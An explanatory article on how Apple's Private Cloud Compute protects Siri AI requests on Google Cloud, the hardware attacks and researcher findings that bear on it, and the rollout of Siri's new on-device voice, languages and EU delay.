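Suppose a user asks Siri AI to compare three builders' quotes in their mail and draft a reply to the best one, and the orchestrator decides that this needs Cloud Pro. Apple has described the route such a request takes. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, checked much of it by taking apart the software on an iPhone and a Mac. They finished their tests in March 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud, so some details may differ there. The main steps are these:

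1. The phone gets its passes in advance. An Apple identity service confirms that the device may use PCC and signs a long-lasting credential without seeing it, using a method called blind signatures. The phone exchanges this credential for a batch of one-time tokens. Apple can recognise a valid token later, but can't tell which user it belongs to.
2. The load balancer proposes a group of servers that are ready for work.
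3. The phone checks each server's attestation and rejects any server that fails.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the accepted servers can open it.
5. The request passes through a relay that another company operates. The relay sees the phone's IP address but can't read the request. PCC's gateway then checks the one-time token, without seeing the address.
6. A protected machine in Google Cloud decrypts the request, and Cloud Pro writes the answer.
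7. The machine returns the answer and deletes the data.

Most of the privacy depends on the third step. A hash function turns a piece of software into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character changes the fingerprint. A security chip in the server signs the fingerprint together with a public encryption key, whose matching private key stays inside the server. The phone checks the signature, looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved releases, and encrypts the request with the public key. If someone alters the server's software, the new fingerprint won't be in the log, and the phone won't send the request.

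Apple can add releases to the log but can't remove one without detection. This makes it hard to secretly run special software on a few servers. However, Apple allowed itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a release can handle requests for weeks before outsiders can examine it. Attestation also doesn't show whether the approved software contains a mistake or whether someone has tampered with the hardware.

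### What replaces Apple's own chips

In Apple's data centres, PCC runs on Apple silicon with a Secure Enclave, the same kind of security chip that protects an iPhone. Google's servers don't have one, so Apple builds on confidential computing there. The owner of a server can normally read the memory of any program running on it. Confidential computing encrypts that memory and isolates the program from the rest of the machine, so that Google can run the server without being able to read the program's data.

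*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Google's side of the system. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (8 June 2026) covers the parts that Apple controls.

| Part | Who supplies it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) | Intel | Isolates a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, on the main processor |
| Nvidia Confidential Computing | Nvidia | Extends the protection to the Blackwell graphics processors used for inference |
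| Titan chip | Google | Helps confirm that the hardware is genuine and that the server starts up with unaltered software |
| Hardware ledger | Apple | Records all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC, in a list that allows additions but no deletions |
| Software approval | Apple | Makes Apple devices refuse any PCC software that Apple hasn't cryptographically approved |

Titan is a root of trust, a component that users have to trust and that the rest of the checking starts from. Apple requires at least two roots of trust, from independent suppliers, for any component that could leak user data if compromised. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, an attacker therefore can't defeat the attestation by breaking the security of Intel, Nvidia or Google alone.

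Apple also went beyond an ordinary confidential computing service, where the customer mostly ignores the software outside the protected virtual machine. In PCC, that software has to meet the same transparency rules as the rest, so Apple and Google engineered an open-source version of it. Inside the protected area, a separate process first reads each request's network data, which is the first step a malicious request could exploit. A second confidential virtual machine, cut off from outside input, holds the keys.

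The software approval prevents Google from secretly installing its own version of the server software and having iPhones accept it. But Google still controls the building, and confidential computing is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine.

### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas that confidential computing creates. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker needs physical access to a server and must place a device between its processor and memory. The researchers recorded the encrypted traffic there and worked out secret keys from it. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared weeks earlier, but they worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail also works on DDR5, the type that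 current servers use.

Some of the stolen keys were attestation keys, which a machine uses to prove that it is genuine. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers obtained some of them from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one. The attack also defeated Nvidia's protection, because it relies on the confidential virtual machine on the main processor.

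Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6. Apple's June announcement doesn't name a processor generation, but TDX is a feature of recent Xeons, so PCC probably uses one of these. TDX has had other kinds of faults too. In February 2026, Google Cloud told customers that it was addressing a vulnerability in TDX's firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware.

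The cryptography shows that a key signed a statement about the software, and TEE.fail showed that a person with the right equipment and access can steal such a key. Nvidia therefore went too far when it promised users of Apple's system that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at their data. So did InfoQ when it called the arrangement cryptographic proof that no operator, including Google, can access that data.

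Apple has considered physical attackers since 2024. For its own servers, it described taking high-resolution images of the components, sealing each machine with a tamper switch, and having an outside observer monitor the checks when machines arrive. In June 2026, it described no such inspection for Google's machines, only the ledger.

Apple didn't mention TEE.fail in its June announcement, but it said it does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" against attackers with privileged access outside the virtual machine. It included side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from indirect signs such as timing or patterns of memory traffic. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, ranked cloud AI systems on four levels, from 0 to 3, at the Confidential Computing Summit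 that month. Only Level 3 includes defences against sophisticated side-channel attacks and compromised hardware supplies, and Apple says PCC has to meet that level even on Google Cloud.

This answer works better against a fake server than against a real one that someone has tampered with. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would still have to satisfy a second root of trust and get a machine listed in the ledger. But a genuine PCC server is already in the ledger, and its Titan chip might keep attesting to it even after someone attached a device to it. The attacker would then see only the requests that happened to reach that server, and would risk discovery.

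The second root of trust also helps less if the suspected attacker is Google, since Google makes Titan. There is no evidence that Google has tried such an attack, and it would have a great deal to lose. But PCC was supposed to make it unnecessary to trust a company because of its commercial incentives.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Apple says that its five requirements "remain exactly the same" on Google Cloud. Researchers have been able to test such claims about PCC on Apple silicon since October 2024, when Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a security guide, some of the source code, rewards of up to $1 million, and a virtual research environment that runs the server software on a Mac.

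An outside researcher found a serious flaw in PCC because Apple had made the software available. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by Drinor Selmanaj, describes the flaw, which was in the software that sets up PCC servers. It let an attacker write files with the highest privileges and redirect a server's telemetry, the operating data about its work. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reported it on 10 August and described the redirected material as data linked to AI requests. The flaw didn't necessarily expose what users had written, but it was serious because PCC is built to stop data from leaving.

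Dittmar and colleagues found smaller problems. PCC accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times. It also accepted tokens from a different Mac, although Apple's documentation described a check that should have caught this. The servers skipped a signature check on the long-lasting credential, even though the check is in Apple's published source code. These gaps mostly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service. One is more of a privacy problem, because a value stored with each token could link several requests to the same credential. Apple reduces that risk by giving only the server that processes the request all the pieces needed to make the link. The researchers reported everything to Apple, which clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

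The skipped signature check also matters because Apple's builds are not reproducible, so outsiders can't compile the published source code and get exactly the file that the servers run. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Apple can therefore confirm that the source matches the running software. The objection is correct but incomplete, because Apple also publishes the finished programs, and researchers can match those to the log and disassemble them. This is slower and more error-prone than reading source code.

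flyingpenguin's other complaint is that Apple repeated an identical promise after moving its most capable model to hardware without the Secure Enclave. In 2024, the security firm behind Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) had praised Apple's use of exactly that chip. It had also called non-targetability a "really interesting design idea" that could soften the effect of hardware leaks. Apple has kept non-targetability on Google's machines, and it matters more there.

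### The summer phase-in

Apple said in June that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections throughout the summer preview period". It didn't specify which protections were missing at the start. Apple may therefore still have been adding some of them when TechCentral.ie reported on 10 August that Apple's privacy protection also applies on Google infrastructure.

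Apple also promised to publish all the software for inspection, to provide research tools, and to give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. An updated security guide and details of the research programme would follow later in the year. By mid-July, Apple had added nothing about PCC to its list of security posts since the June announcement, and InfoQ still described the publication of the Google Cloud software as a future step.

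The guide did change. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policies and terms, captured a version on 14 August that was still in place on 21 October, and compared its contents page with an earlier one. The August contents page lists dozens of topics. None of its headings or summaries mentions Google Cloud, Intel TDX, Nvidia or Titan, though the pages they link to might. The entry for the virtual research environment mentions a "research variant" but doesn't connect it with Google's servers.

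The contents page also lists "transitive trust", under which one PCC server can check another's attestation on the phone's behalf, so the phone doesn't check every machine that handles a request. Another entry covers an agent for longer conversations that keeps "bounded cross-request state", so some data carries over from one request to the next. That could be compatible with stateless computation if the data disappears when the conversation ends, but the contents page doesn't specify what the limit is.

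There is no clear sign, then, that Apple completed the protections on schedule or opened the Google servers to researchers, though it may have done both without announcing it. The independent audit report that Apple (2026) published doesn't resolve this, because it covers Apple's controls over setting up PCC from May 2025 to April 2026, a period that ends before the Google expansion.

Lovejoy called PCC on Google's servers "the one area where we effectively have to take on trust" that the protections work as well there as on Apple's own. He thought there might be weaknesses Apple hadn't yet found, though he didn't suspect it of misleading anyone. That seems fair, but he was too generous to the older system when he wrote that any qualified expert could check it. Experts can check much of it, and those who did found that it didn't always work as documented.

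### Governments, locations and consent

Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what happens if a government makes a demand that Google has to obey and Apple wouldn't. If PCC works as designed, Google has no readable requests to hand over and no old ones in storage. A government could instead order Google to tamper with its machines, which brings back the problem of physical access. Sandhu also argued that Apple moved to Google Cloud out of business need and designed the privacy protections to make the move acceptable. Even if he is right about the motive, that doesn't affect whether the protections work.

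InfoQ noted that the companies also hadn't disclosed which Google Cloud regions they use. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked how anyone could tell where a given request had gone, and whether companies in regulated industries could keep their data in one region. The post shows no reply from Apple. iPhones record PCC's transparency data in the Apple Intelligence Report, but a user would consult it after the request had been sent.

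Apple asks permission before sending data to Google Cloud for some features, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features*. The prompt appears when people generate shapes in Apple's iWork apps on iOS 26, and for similar features in the drawing app Freeform on iOS 27. 9to5Mac didn't report such a prompt for Siri AI. Dittmar and colleagues found that the previous system automatically determined whether to use PCC, didn't tell the user, and had no setting to keep every request on the device.

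## The new Siri voice and its early release

A recent iPhone can produce Siri AI's voice itself, even when a server writes the answer. Apple rebuilt that voice too. T3's *Siri's new voice is now available to try on your iPhone* reported on 12 August 2026 that owners of a few iPhone models could start adjusting it, five weeks before the official release.

### Public beta 3

A beta is an unfinished version of a program that a company releases for testing. Apple runs two series of betas for the iPhone. Developer betas come first, so that developers can adapt their apps to the new system. Apple opened Siri AI to developers on 8 June, the day it announced the assistant. Public betas follow for any owner who wants to try the software early, and Apple planned the first one for July. Apple numbers the two series separately, which is why *The new iOS 27 beta further expands Siri voice customization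 options* (Mayo, 2026) covered beta 5 in the same week that T3 covered public beta 3.

To get the public beta, an owner signed up on Apple's beta website and then selected it under Software Update in the phone's Settings. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* warned that the software might be buggy or unstable and recommended backing up all data first.

The voice settings had been visible since June, but according to MacRumors' *Everything New in iOS 27 Beta 2*, they did nothing in the first developer beta, and Apple labelled them "Coming Soon" in the second. T3 reported that they stayed greyed out until public beta 3.

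### Pace, expressivity and the number of voices

The settings include two sliders. Pace controls how fast Siri talks, and expressivity controls how much emotion and emphasis it puts into a sentence. Each has five levels, so every voice has 25 combinations. Mendes (2026) reported in June that there is also a menu of accents (*You'll need the latest Apple devices to customize the new Siri's voice*).

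Reports from that week differ on how many voices the sliders worked with. T3 mentioned two base voices. Mayo wrote that eleven voices supported the sliders, but then counted eight American and four British voices, a total of twelve.

Mayo's article may explain T3's number. He wrote that the sliders worked with only two new American voices in earlier developer betas, and that beta 5 extended them to all the American voices and the existing British ones. T3 was probably describing the two new voices, or an earlier version of the software. The difference between eleven and twelve is harder to explain. Twelve is more likely to be right because Mayo broke the total down by accent, but Apple doesn't appear to have published a count that would settle it.

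### How the phone produces speech

The new voices come from AFM 3 Core Advanced, the larger of Apple's two on-device models. Apple hasn't described how the model produces sound, but developers commonly divide recorded speech into very short slices and give each slice a code from a fixed list. A model can then predict the next code much as it predicts the next word, and a separate decoder turns the codes back into sound. A language model has an advantage here because it can stress words according to the meaning of the sentence.

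Speech has to arrive at least as fast as the phone plays it, or the voice will stall. This probably explains why Apple uses the model's smallest setting for speech, with 1 billion of its 20 billion parameters active. Suppose that a second of speech takes 25 codes and that each parameter takes up 2 bits, as estimated earlier. The phone then has to read this much from its working memory for every second of speech:

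- 1 billion active parameters: 25 × 0.25 GB = 6.25 GB
- 4 billion active parameters: 25 × 1 GB = 25 GB
- All 20 billion parameters: 25 × 5 GB = 125 GB

The rate of 25 codes a second is only an illustration, but the proportions hold at any rate.

Many devices that run Siri AI can't run Core Advanced, so they don't get the new voices. PPC Land (2026) listed the requirements that Apple gave in June:

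| Device | Siri AI | New voices |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, and all models from the 16 on | Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max |
| iPad | M1 chip or later, or iPad mini with A17 Pro | M4 or later, with at least 12 GB of memory |
| Mac | M1 or later | M3 or later, with at least 12 GB of memory |
| Vision Pro | Yes | M5 model only |

The standard iPhone 17 is missing from the last column, although it came out alongside the 17 Pro. T3 attributed the limit to the A19 Pro chip, which the three supported iPhones share. The requirements for iPads and Macs show that memory matters too.

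However, speech alone needs about a quarter of a gigabyte for its active parameters, which is less than the smaller AFM 3 Core probably uses on older phones. Apple could presumably have made a separate small speech model for those phones. It chose instead to use one large model for several features, so a phone that can't run it gets none of them.

According to PhoneArena, Apple tied the new voices to the iPhone 18 Pro at its September event. That was a launch presentation for a new phone, so it doesn't mean the 17 Pro had lost them.

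### Apple's listening tests

Apple tested the voice by having people rate speech from Core Advanced and from the system already used in its products on a five-point scale. It then averaged the ratings for each system to get a mean opinion score.

| Speech | Existing system | Core Advanced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.87 | 4.15 | 0.28 |
| Conversational text | 3.82 | 4.24 | 0.42 |

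A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 out of 100 ratings going up by one point. Apple considers even a rise of 0.1 highly noticeable to customers. The old system scored slightly lower on conversational text than it did overall, while the new one scored higher. A model that uses the meaning of the text should help most with casual language, which depends more on tone than a weather forecast does.

Apple published two pairs of recordings with the scores. In one, Siri reads out a notification from a group chat in which three people discuss a book club. In the other, it gives walking directions past a shoe shop with red awnings and asks, "Do you see it?"

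Apple called the judges "human evaluators" and didn't say whether they were its own employees, as the graders in its text tests were. It also didn't give the number of ratings, but the test needn't have been large. For a difference *d* between two averages to be twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for ruling out chance, each system needs about

*n* = 2 × (2*s*/*d*)²

independent ratings, where *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings. If *s* is 0.8, a plausible value on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.28 requires about 65 ratings for each system. A company of Apple's size could easily have collected many more.

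A bigger limitation is that Apple didn't publish scores for a human speaker or for another company's voice, including Google's, so the test shows only that Apple improved on its own earlier work. The scores also date from June, before the sliders worked.

Core Advanced also handles dictation, again with 1 billion active parameters. Evaluators who compared its transcripts with those of Apple's previous system preferred the new one 44.7% of the time and the old one 17.6%, and had no preference 37.7% of the time. The new system also did better on six narrower measures, including punctuation, capturing the speaker's meaning, and dealing with hesitations such as "um".

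### Google's part in the voice

The voice is a good test of what "built in" means because Google's part in it is so limited. The phone generates the sound, so no Google server is involved at that stage. Apple says Siri AI contains no Google client software either, and reading a sentence aloud doesn't require looking anything up. In these respects, TechCentral.ie's headline is right about the voice.

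But the model that produces the voice is one of the four that Apple refined with Gemini's outputs. Gemini therefore influenced the model during training, and that influence remains even if the phone stays offline. As with the other models, Apple hasn't disclosed whether its weights began as Google's.

It isn't clear whether Gemini's outputs affected the sound of the voice. If they were all text, they may have improved the model's writing and handling of meaning, while the pronunciation and tone came from recordings. Apple could also have used speech from a Gemini model, but it hasn't said so. Separately, the words Siri reads out may have come from AFM 3 Cloud Pro on a machine in Google's data centre.

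Apple's image features are a clearer example of Google technology in a finished product. PPC Land reported that pictures from Image Playground, and photos edited with Apple Intelligence, carry a hidden watermark that identifies them as AI-made or AI-edited. The watermark uses SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed. The announcement PPC Land described covered pictures, not speech. This doesn't contradict Apple's denials about Siri AI, because SynthID is neither a Gemini model nor part of the Gemini assistant, but it would be too broad to say that Apple Intelligence as a whole contains no Google technology.

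### The September release

Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, with Siri AI in English only. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) said that Apple used Gemini models in training what powers the assistant, a more careful description of Google's role than many of the June headlines gave.

Siri AI was still a beta, even though it came with a finished operating system. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026) also noted its usage limits. Apple said it set limits because some features rely on powerful server models, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple confirms Siri AI launches in English this month*. Most plans for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, raise the limits. Apple's explanation wouldn't justify a limit on the new voice, which runs on the owner's phone.

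Siri AI also had a waiting list. By early November, Apple said the list applied only at times of high demand, according to a MacRumors headline.

Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October with iOS 27.2, as it had promised in September. These versions were also betas, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Adds Five Languages to Siri AI Beta Through 27.2 Updates* (2026). In *Siri AI Adds Languages*, Tsai (2026) quoted Apple's plan to add Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year.

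The Chinese portal 新浪网 (2026) reported on 4 November, in *苹果iOS 27.3扩展Siri AI*, that the first beta of iOS 27.3 already included Traditional Chinese. MacRumors reported a second beta on 16 November, and Apple doesn't appear to have released the finished update by early December. Siri AI therefore officially works in six languages, with four more on the way.

Apple's other AI features support 16 languages. Apple hasn't announced a Siri AI release date for six of them: Danish, Dutch, German, Italian, Swedish and Simplified Chinese. The first five are spoken mainly in the European Union, where Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on iPhones. Simplified Chinese is the standard written language of mainland China, where Apple doesn't offer Siri AI at all. Apple seems to have started with the languages that would reach the most people able to use Siri AI, though it hasn't given this as the reason.

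### Why EU iPhones don't have it

Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors. Apple said regulators had accepted none of its several proposals for launching Siri AI while "safely supporting other virtual assistants". As Apple described it, the disagreement is over competing assistants' access to the iPhone, not over Gemini or Google's servers.

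ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reported that Apple and the European Commission were already blaming each other the day after the announcement. In August, Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026) pointed to a question-and-answer page in which the Commission disputed Apple's claim that the law prevented a launch.

In early October, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman thought the delay would last at least about five more months, until March 2027, according to van Genabith (2026) in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*. Van Genabith accuses Apple of blackmailing the EU and says Gurman also sees the delay as a way of putting pressure on the Commission. Apple said on 26 October that it was working constructively with the EU to find "a path forward", but gave no date.

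The EU restriction covers the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch, but Apple offers Siri AI there on Macs and the Vision Pro. TechCentral.ie's readers in Ireland can therefore use it in English on a recent Mac, but not on an iPhone, even one powerful enough for the new voice. Dutch users have the same choice of devices but have to talk to Siri AI in a language other than Dutch.
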